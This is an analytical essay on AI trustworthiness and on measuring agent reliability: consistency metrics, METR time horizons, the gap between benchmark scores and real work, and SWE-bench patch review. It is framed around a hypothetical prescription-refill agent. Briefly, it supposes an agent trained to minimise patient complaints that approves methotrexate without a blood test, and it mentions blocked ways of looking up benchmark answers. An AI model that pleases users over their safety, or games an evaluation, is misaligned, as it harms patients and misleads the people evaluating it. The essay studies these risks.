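A sceptic could accept all this and still say that it makes an AI system only reliable, not trustworthy. A heart ought to pump, but it doesn't owe this to anyone, and nobody feels betrayed when it fails. Simion and Kelp could answer that betrayal is part of the human-centred view of trustworthiness they want to replace. The two sides would then disagree about whether trust requires the possibility of betrayal, which facts about machines will not settle.

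A more practical difficulty is that a system's history may give it the wrong function. Suppose refill agents sell well because clinics that use them get fewer complaints. Keeping complaints down would then help explain why such agents exist, and the agent that approves methotrexate without a recent blood test would be doing its job. We could avoid this result by counting only benefits to patients, but that is a moral judgement about the function, not a finding from its history. New kinds of system also have little history, so their obligations would have to come mostly from design, which brings back the problem of the defective detector.

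### Trustworthy as an institution is

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock think that existing accounts face a dilemma. Some reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which rules out AI from the start, while the rest demand so little that trustworthiness is no different from reliability. They propose modeling trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions instead. A benefits office, for example, doesn't have goodwill the way a person does, but a claimant can still ask whether it deserves trust.

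On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task and responds to the morally important facts of the setting in which people use it, and there is public evidence of both. At the clinic, the date of a blood test is one of these facts, but the patient's postcode is not. The manager could check whether the system responds to such facts by reusing the test for trying. This account requires more than a high count of correct answers, but it doesn't assume that the machine has motives.

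Purves and colleagues limit the account to systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. It covers the refill agent, because each request requires a decision about whether a patient qualifies for a drug. It probably doesn't cover self-driving cars, which would then be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, although people often ask whether they are trustworthy.

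The demand for public evidence also means that if two vendors sold identical agents and only one published its test results, only that vendor's agent could be trustworthy. This would be strange if trustworthiness belonged to the software alone. It makes more sense if we are judging the software together with the organisation that runs it, which is how Purves and colleagues understand AI.

### Competence and alignment, system and developer

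In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that users can trust an assistant or its developer, and can trust each for its competence or its alignment. In their view, a trustworthy assistant can do what it should do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. To build one, developers need the necessary skill, as well as motives and commitments that lead them to align it with users.

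Two of their examples show why it helps to consider the developer separately. A medical assistant trained on forum posts by amateurs may give unsafe advice that its developer never intended, which more careful training could fix. A travel assistant may steer users towards airlines that have paid for promotion, as its developer planned, so users need protection from the developer's incentives.

Manzini and colleagues agree with the sceptics that an AI system has no motives and cannot truly betray anyone. They still apply the word "trust" to it, partly because AI systems are complex and act with some independence, which leaves users uncertain about what they will do. They add that many people feel they trust AI even when they know it is a machine. Neither reason is strong, since sailors are uncertain about the weather without trusting it, and people may feel trust toward something to which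 the concept does not apply. A better answer to the sceptics is that developers have motives and can betray the people who use their products.

Alignment with users is hard to apply when users want different things. A patient may want her methotrexate today, while her doctor wants a blood test first. The test is in the patient's interest even if she doesn't want it, so an assistant that followed her wishes could harm her. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should follow.

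They want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside bodies that can check both. Such evidence reduces the need for trust because people can use it to verify claims. But they say that with systems this complex, documentation can only be a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof.

### Trust as a decision to stop checking

People can trust machines without supposing that the machines, or anyone behind them, have good motives. C. Thi Nguyen argued in 2022 that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will work, as a climber trusts a rope. Ferrario and colleagues had earlier given a similar account for medicine. In their account, a doctor first checks a system's recommendations and judges how good they are. She trusts the system once she is willing to rely on it without seeking more evidence.

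On this account, Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him after all, once they stopped checking their clocks against anything else. Durán and Pozzi further object that mere reliance often involves no checking either. Few people, for example, inspect a chair before they sit down. For the clinic, the larger problem is that such trust may be undeserved. A doctor too tired to read the approvals would count as trusting the agent completely.

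Ferrario's December 2025 paper deals with this problem by treating trust as a measurable property of reliance, namely its efficiency, rather than as an extra factor added to reliance. If a doctor takes a minute to read each of 300 approvals a week, reading them all takes five hours. If she reads only one in twenty, it takes 15 minutes, and her reliance involves much more trust.

Ferrario thinks we should expect three things of our reliance on AI. It should be efficient; it should be appropriate, which researchers can measure by how well the person and the system perform together; and it should rest on the system's actual capabilities. The tired doctor's reliance fails the last condition. Trustworthiness is then whatever combination of capabilities gives people good reason to rely on a system with little checking.

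This lets experimenters measure trust, which is a gain in a field where, as Ferrario reports, reviews have found no consistent body of evidence. Sceptics could accept it, since it attributes no motives to machines. But it leaves the hard part of the question unanswered, because the clinic still needs to know which capabilities would justify reading only one approval in twenty, and whether accuracy is enough or the agent must also show when it is unsure.

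### Reliability without looking inside

Many engineers hope to justify relying on AI systems by making them explainable. Juan Manuel Durán and his co-authors have developed an alternative called computational reliabilism, named after reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. A doctor could therefore be justified in accepting an algorithm's output without understanding the algorithm.

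The case against depending on explanations is that they often come from a second program, which may itself be wrong or biased. Checking that program would take a third, and so on. Computational reliabilism instead uses three indicators of reliability: the technical quality of the system, including how well its makers have tested it and prepared its data; the science built into it; and the scrutiny that other researchers give to its results.

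Durán and Pozzi illustrate the last of these with baricitinib, a drug that the company BenevolentAI used machine learning to identify as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers pointed out that it could increase herpes infections in some patients. The BenevolentAI team agreed and advised caution for those patients. The exchange gave doctors better grounds for using the result, though nobody had examined the algorithm's inner workings.

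The standard as it stands is too low for dangerous work. An algorithm counts as reliable if it gives scientifically valuable outputs more often than not, so one that told a cancer patient she was healthy could still qualify. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge this problem, and also warn that when only a few indicators are available, each may be given too much weight.

Computational reliabilism is compatible with the sceptics' view because it concerns reliance, which is only one part of trust. Durán and Pozzi argue that the other part matters too, and cite a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. They call the network reliable but say a judge could not trust it, because sentencing people for the shape of their noses would violate their rights. But it is unclear whether the network was reliable at any task a court needs, since sorting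 photographs is different from establishing guilt.

### Handlers and dogs

Wood asks how people should treat AI systems, setting aside the question of what these systems are. Wood argues that in war and medicine, people should see themselves as handlers of these systems rather than users. A military dog is a useful comparison. Its handler cannot see into its mind, and it may disobey orders, but soldiers have long trusted dogs with dangerous work. This trust comes from familiarity, which lets a handler sense when the dog is likely to misbehave.

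Training affects how a dog does a task as well as whether it succeeds. If told to fetch, a hunting retriever and a guide dog will probably both bring the object back, but the retriever will bolt for it, while the guide dog will first check that its owner is safe. Wood concludes that handlers should take part in an AI system's training and try to trick or break it to learn what makes it go wrong. Since they decide when to let it work unsupervised, they are responsible for what it does.

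Wood notes where the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in one AI system can spread to every machine that runs the same software, whereas a frightened dog affects only its own mission. Bad data or enemy interference can mislead an AI system, so its handler has to watch for different warning signs. Attachment to a machine can also become dangerous. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood also finds it unclear how an AI system could be sincere with its handler, as a dog can be. This leaves the moral side of trust, as people ordinarily understand it, incomplete for AI systems.

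The proposal avoids the category mistake, because it asks handlers to treat the system as a partner whether or not it is one. But working with a system may teach handlers little about its rare errors. If the refill agent wrongly approves one request in ten thousand, a doctor who reads 300 a week will see such an error about once every eight months, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Provoking failures during training would teach her more, but a clinic usually buys a finished product. It also seems unfair to hold her responsible for a fault she had no chance to discover.

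### What turns on the dispute

Some of these disagreements would change what the clinic's manager looks for. Others would change only what she calls the result.

| The agent | Who would call it trustworthy | Who would object | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides blood-pressure renewals correctly and refers everything else | Hawley, if nobody has promised more | Simion and Kelp, if its function is to handle the full range of requests | Share of requests referred, and errors among those it decides |
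| Decides correctly, but the vendor keeps all test results secret | Simion and Kelp | Purves and colleagues | Published results that outsiders can check |
| Has decided correctly so far, but its training rewarded a lack of complaints | Nobody outright, though a computational reliabilist might call it reliable | Manzini and colleagues | Requests where the right decision would annoy the patient, and records of what the training rewarded |
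| Is competent, aligned and open to public checks | Simion and Kelp, Purves and colleagues and Manzini and colleagues | Ryan and Metzinger | None |

In the last case, nothing the agent could do would change the sceptics' minds, because they object to what it is. They may still differ from others about whom to blame when it fails. Bryson would direct a harmed patient's complaint to the company, while Wood would start with the handler.

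The third agent poses the greatest risk in work where errors are costly. Its record alone cannot expose the problem, because so far the right decision has also been the one that avoids complaints. The manager needs to see how it handles cases in which a correct refusal will make a patient angry, and to know what the vendor rewarded. She can ask for both without deciding whether a machine has motives. She needs this evidence whether she sides with Ryan and writes "reliable" in the contract or sides with Simion and Kelp and writes "trustworthy".

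## How is the reliability of an AI system measured?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy, but most agree that it would at least have to be reliable. A single success rate is not enough to show that a system is reliable. Suppose the clinic's manager is choosing between two refill agents that each decide 90% of her test requests correctly. One may get the same tenth of the requests wrong every time, while the other gets a different tenth wrong on each run. She has to run the same requests repeatedly to tell the agents apart.

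### Success at least once and success every time

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two scores. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k* tries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats pass@k as a measure of best-case capability and pass^k as a strict measure of consistency. The scores are equal when *k* is 1, and the gap between them usually widens as *k* grows.

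| | Agent A always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks | Agent B solves every task nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | Almost 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency (explained below) | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If agent B's runs succeed or fail independently, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. A patient who renews the same drug every month would therefore have a 43% chance of getting eight correct decisions in a row. Agent A would always make the right decision for nine patients in ten and always make the wrong one for the tenth.

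Over a week of 300 requests, both agents make about 30 mistakes. Agent A's are easier to plan around, because if it always goes wrong on methotrexate, the manager can send those requests to a doctor. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that people can divide work with an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, but not with one that fails unpredictably. Agent B's mistakes are random, however, so the clinic could reduce them by running it several times on each request and taking the majority decision. With three runs it would be right about 97% of the time, and with five, 99%. Voting would not help agent A, because it would make the same mistake each time.

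Developers now publish some scores of this kind. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it solved each question either every time or never, or as high as 91%, if it had the same chance of solving every question.

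### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of resources such as money, across runs of the same task |
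| Robustness | Success under normal conditions with success when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its results, using calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is when it does |

Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also gave each agent five rewordings of every task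 and, in separate runs, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could. Results still varied from run to run, because servers can round numbers differently depending on how busy they are. An agent at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the study suggests.

Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which continues the study online, now covers 15 agents and reports the same pattern after its maintainers blocked several ways of looking up GAIA's answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

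Accuracy on the tracker's leaderboard ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two are on different scales, so comparing the ranges directly exaggerates how much less reliability varies. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and nearly all the agents score high on robustness, which narrows the range of the average.

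In the robustness tests, failing tools did little harm to most agents' performance, but rewording the instructions did more. One agent on the leaderboard kept only 76% of its usual success rate after rewording, while the best kept 96%. At the clinic, an agent that is sensitive to wording might handle "please renew my tablets" correctly but mishandle "I'm running low". This is a serious weakness in a system that reads patients' messages, because patients word their requests in different ways.

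Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged whether agents had broken the rules, so the safety figures depend partly on how reliable that model is.

### A formula that needed correcting

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. For one task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 1/4, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the corrected formula:

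consistency = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when the runs split evenly. Its overall score is the average across tasks. Agent B has a success rate (*p*) of 0.9 on every task, so its consistency is (2*p* − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64.

The February 2026 version of the paper divided by *p*(1 − *p*) instead of 1/4. It also used the sample variance, which estimates the spread of a whole population from a few cases. For *K* runs, the sample variance is *K*/(*K* − 1) times the observed variance. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the program raised to 0. Four successes out of five and three out of five both scored 0, but under the corrected formula they score 0.36 and 0.04. Readers of the preprint reported the mistake to the team.

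The corrected score can still be misleading. With only five runs, agent B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because results from so few runs often look more consistent than the agent really is. An agent can also score well by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard solves 17% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten more accurate agents.

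An improvement can even lower the consistency score. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, which gives it a consistency of 1. Its successor still solves the first 50 every time and now solves the others half the time. Average success has risen from 50% to 75%, but consistency has fallen to 0.5. Pass^8 would hardly change, because a task solved half the time is rarely solved eight times in a row. Pass^8 is the safer score for a buyer, because an agent can't raise it by failing more often.

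Something similar may explain one of the study's more surprising findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. But part of the pattern could arise because a small model that has no chance at a hard task fails it every time, while a larger one sometimes succeeds. Some models became more consistent as GAIA's tasks got harder, which fits this explanation, though others became less consistent.

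An agent's actions can vary between runs, as well as its outcomes. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but to take them in a different order. If the refill agent sometimes tells a patient that her tablets are on the way before it checks her blood test, an interruption between the two steps would leave her with a false message, even if every completed run ends in the right decision.

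### Confidence that matches the average but not the case

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so an agent that says it is 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how consistently an agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The team paired every success with every failure and measured how often the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would get about 0.5.

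An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If agent B assigns 90% confidence to every decision and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a doctor with time to check only 30 decisions choose which ones to check. An agent that assigns 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. It would be more useful to a clinic that wants to refer doubtful cases.

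Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models and is best in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. On the leaderboard, calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, while discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent solves 80% of its tasks but has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its stated confidence is almost no help in identifying the 20% it gets wrong.

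Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for calibration, but they cannot confirm it. Some of the improvement could also have occurred without agents getting better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is 40 points overconfident when it succeeds half the time, but only 10 points overconfident when it succeeds 80% of the time. Its calibration improves because its accuracy has risen, while its discrimination stays as poor as before. Faulty tests can distort calibration too. Agents looked better calibrated when the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

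### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures reliability against the length of a task, defined as the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster.

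METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is:

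chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon in METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

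An AI system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always solve some of them and always fail others. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore behaved like agent A on most of these tasks and more like agent B on the rest. A manager who could identify the third it always solves would find it far more useful than its average success rate suggests.

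METR does not report a 99% horizon, although a clinic would want one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because if 2% of tasks are impossible to complete as written, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

The published horizons are uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range of plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR also warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks at the time were long enough to make the best models fail.

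How long a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

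### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks are harder partly because they contain more chances to fail. An agent that has a 1% chance of error at each step and cannot recover from errors would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it caught and repaired half of its errors, it would succeed 61% of the time.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a simple model could explain METR's early results. In this model, an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so its chance of success falls exponentially with task length. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the horizon for any probability *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*). A 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80% and just under 24 minutes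 at 99%.

Measured 80% horizons have been shorter than Ord's model predicts. METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The table compares these measurements with Ord's model and extends both that model and METR's curve to 99%.

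| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, measured | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% horizon, if the risk is constant | 44 min | 93 min |
| 80% horizon, measured | 25 min | 27 min |
| 99% horizon, if the risk is constant | 2 min | 4 min |
| 99% horizon, if METR's curve holds | About 30 seconds | About 7 seconds |

The 99% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than most of those tested, so they are unsuitable for planning. They do show how much the estimates depend on the choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two curves agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of more than 30 at 99%. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often an agent fails at short, routine work such as a refill request.

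OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that success declines more slowly with task length than it would under a constant risk of failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of those needing four to eight. Under a constant risk, doubling the task length should square the success rate, which would give about 21% for the longer tasks.

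A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the two-hour tasks, but it should have had them on nearly all if every task carried the same risk. When some tasks are easy for an agent and others impossible, average success falls more gradually as length increases, because some long tasks are still easy. Some short tasks are also hard, and failures on them lower the 80% horizon. Ord's model summarizes average success fairly well, but it doesn't give the risk on any particular task.

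### Is reliability lagging behind?

METR describes the trends for horizons at 50% and 80% success rates as very similar, and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow. On this measure, reliability seems to be keeping up, whereas Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it lags behind accuracy. Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities.

METR's 80% horizon is an average over tasks. An agent can reach 80% at a given task length by solving every task in 80% of attempts, or by always solving 80% of the tasks and never solving the rest. The horizon would be the same in both cases, but outcome consistency would be 0.36 in the first and 1.0 in the second. METR's trend therefore doesn't show whether agents are becoming more consistent. It also doesn't show whether they cope with rewording or know when they are wrong.

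The Princeton scores have the opposite limitation. Rabanser and colleagues designed them to be as independent of accuracy as possible, so they can stay flat while an agent becomes more dependable in the everyday sense that it fails less often. As a model improves, it begins to succeed every time on some tasks where it used to succeed occasionally, which raises consistency. That gain can be cancelled out by tasks where it used to fail every time and now succeeds occasionally, which lowers consistency.

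If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it needs 2.3 doublings to reach today's 50% horizon, which would take about eight months at the pace METR reported in November. Under Ord's model, a 99% horizon would take about 22 months to reach the same length. People who keep giving agents the longest tasks the agents can sometimes do will keep seeing frequent failures, even though any given task becomes safer to hand over with time.

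The 50% and 80% horizons follow parallel trends only over long periods. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The 80% horizon then rose to about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam gives this figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but doubts that such results carry over to real work. Fithian's analysis suggests one reason for the irregular growth. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for a machine, so a small change in ability or in the fitted curve can move the horizon a long way within that range.

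Some disagreement may still remain. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, while the Princeton team found the least progress on GAIA's open-ended tasks. The tracker's newest models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra. For the clinic, METR's trend is a reason to expect that next year's agent will make fewer mistakes on the same requests, but not that it will identify the requests it gets wrong.

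### People as the yardstick

People are unreliable too, so it seems fairer to compare an agent's failure rate with that of the person who would otherwise do the work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. By this standard, an agent that completes half of a set of very long tasks may be doing well if professionals also complete half.

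The comparison depends heavily on who the people are and how researchers count their failures. METR's usual method uses only successful attempts. If two contractors finished a task in four hours and three others gave up after ten, METR would record it as a four-hour task, although most skilled people could not do it in eight. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

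The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone's times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the growth rate stays the same. But if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

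The baseline also makes the agents look better than they are because METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project. METR thinks their times are probably too long for a real expert, and Naam puts the gap at up to tenfold. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might then take about three hours for the person the agent would replace.

A weak baseline would matter just as much at the clinic. Suppose the refill agent gets 2% of requests wrong. Experienced pharmacists with the full records and plenty of time might get 1% wrong, and temporary staff at the end of a long shift might get 4% wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the agent halves the error rate of the temporary staff, even though it makes twice as many errors as the experienced pharmacists. The manager should compare the agent with the people who decide the clinic's requests now, under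 their usual conditions, and give both the same records.

The manager should also count serious mistakes separately, since an agent could make fewer errors than the staff and still approve more methotrexate requests without a blood test. Measuring the staff's consistency is harder, because a pharmacist who sees the same request eight times will remember it. She would have to change the names and spread the copies over several months. If her pharmacists approved one request and referred an identical one as often as the agent does, its inconsistency would be no reason to prefer them.

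## Does success on tests carry over to real work?

Suppose the refill agent makes fewer mistakes than the clinic's pharmacists on 500 test requests, run after run. The manager still has to judge whether it will do as well on next month's requests. That judgment depends on the test's construct validity and ecological validity. A test has construct validity if its scores measure the ability it is meant to measure, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble those in which people will use the system.

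### The right ability and the right conditions

The manager takes her test requests from the clinic's files. When pharmacists referred a request, they usually left a note in the record, such as "passed to the doctor". If she forgets to remove those notes, the agent can use them to match the pharmacists' decisions, and her test lacks construct validity because it measures whether the agent can find a note. The test lacks ecological validity if every record is complete and each request arrives alone, because at work a hospital letter may arrive a day late and a patient may send a correction to her first message.

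A test can have either property without the other. A multiple-choice test on drug interactions may measure knowledge of pharmacology accurately, even though work at the clinic doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. A trial week with live requests would match the work exactly, but if the clinic scored it by counting complaints, it would measure how well the agent pleases patients. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators who confuse a metric with the criterion it stands for can no longer judge whether the metric is good.

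Most AI benchmarks consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In real work, Lee points out, goals may change and people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between real work and the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. A program can score all of METR's tasks, and none involves other agents. Few penalize a single mistake or limit the resources an agent can use, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. An agent that handles prescription refills, by contrast, deals with patients who reply and records that change overnight, and it can't reverse a refill once the patient has taken the drug.

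Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's results goes too far, since a model that cannot finish a tidy version of a task is unlikely to finish an untidy one. But the list is a good reason not to use a model's time horizon to predict how well it will work in a clinic.

### Why passing an examination means less for a model

A pharmacist's licensing exam covers only a small part of the job. It works for humans because those who pass nearly always have many of the skills it doesn't test. Someone who can answer questions about methotrexate has nearly always spent years in classrooms and dispensaries. She can probably also read a crooked letter, notice that two patients have the same name, and remember that she approved the same request yesterday.

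A model gets the same mark differently, through training on an enormous amount of text, including textbooks and past papers. It may therefore answer the methotrexate question perfectly and still mix up the two patients. The examiners can't use their experience of human candidates to predict which everyday skills a model will lack.

Users of the newest models describe this unevenness. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. Ethan Mollick reports in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a games console on its first attempt, without public instructions. Mollick still finds that it does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, and says these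 gaps are now harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

These are impressions, and a model's abilities are somewhat related to one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, which would make little sense if a model's rank on one didn't help predict its rank on the others. A high exam score is therefore a fair reason to expect one model to do better than another at related work, but a much weaker reason to expect it to do that work as well as a person with the same score.

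### Medical advice to the public

A model can also contain the knowledge that a test measures but fail to convey it to users. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

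When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

Participants often left out details that the models needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and many participants didn't include the right one in their final answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, so a developer who tested only with them would have missed much of the problem.

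The three models date from 2024, and a current model might ask better questions. The participants were also acting out an illness rather than worrying about a real one. The gap still matters when reading medical benchmarks, because the models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than the people using them. The clinic's agent could perform worse for the same reason whenever it relies on what patients write. A test in which a pharmacist types out each patient's circumstances in full would not detect this problem.

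### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring seems safest in software, since a program can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems that users reported in open-source software. An AI agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) and succeeds if the patched software passes automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this standard with the one that matters to a software project, which is whether its maintainers would accept the patch.

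METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so their judgement was noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

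Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to their style or length. Whether these working patches count as failures depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know if a model can repair a fault may ignore clumsy style, but a maintainer who will have to alter the code for years can't.

An earlier METR comparison used 18 much harder tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of its code ready to merge as it stood.

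METR notes that each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections, and that better prompting might have removed many of the faults in style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The finding therefore doesn't establish a limit on what models can do, but it is a reason to interpret the benchmark's scores with caution.

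### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

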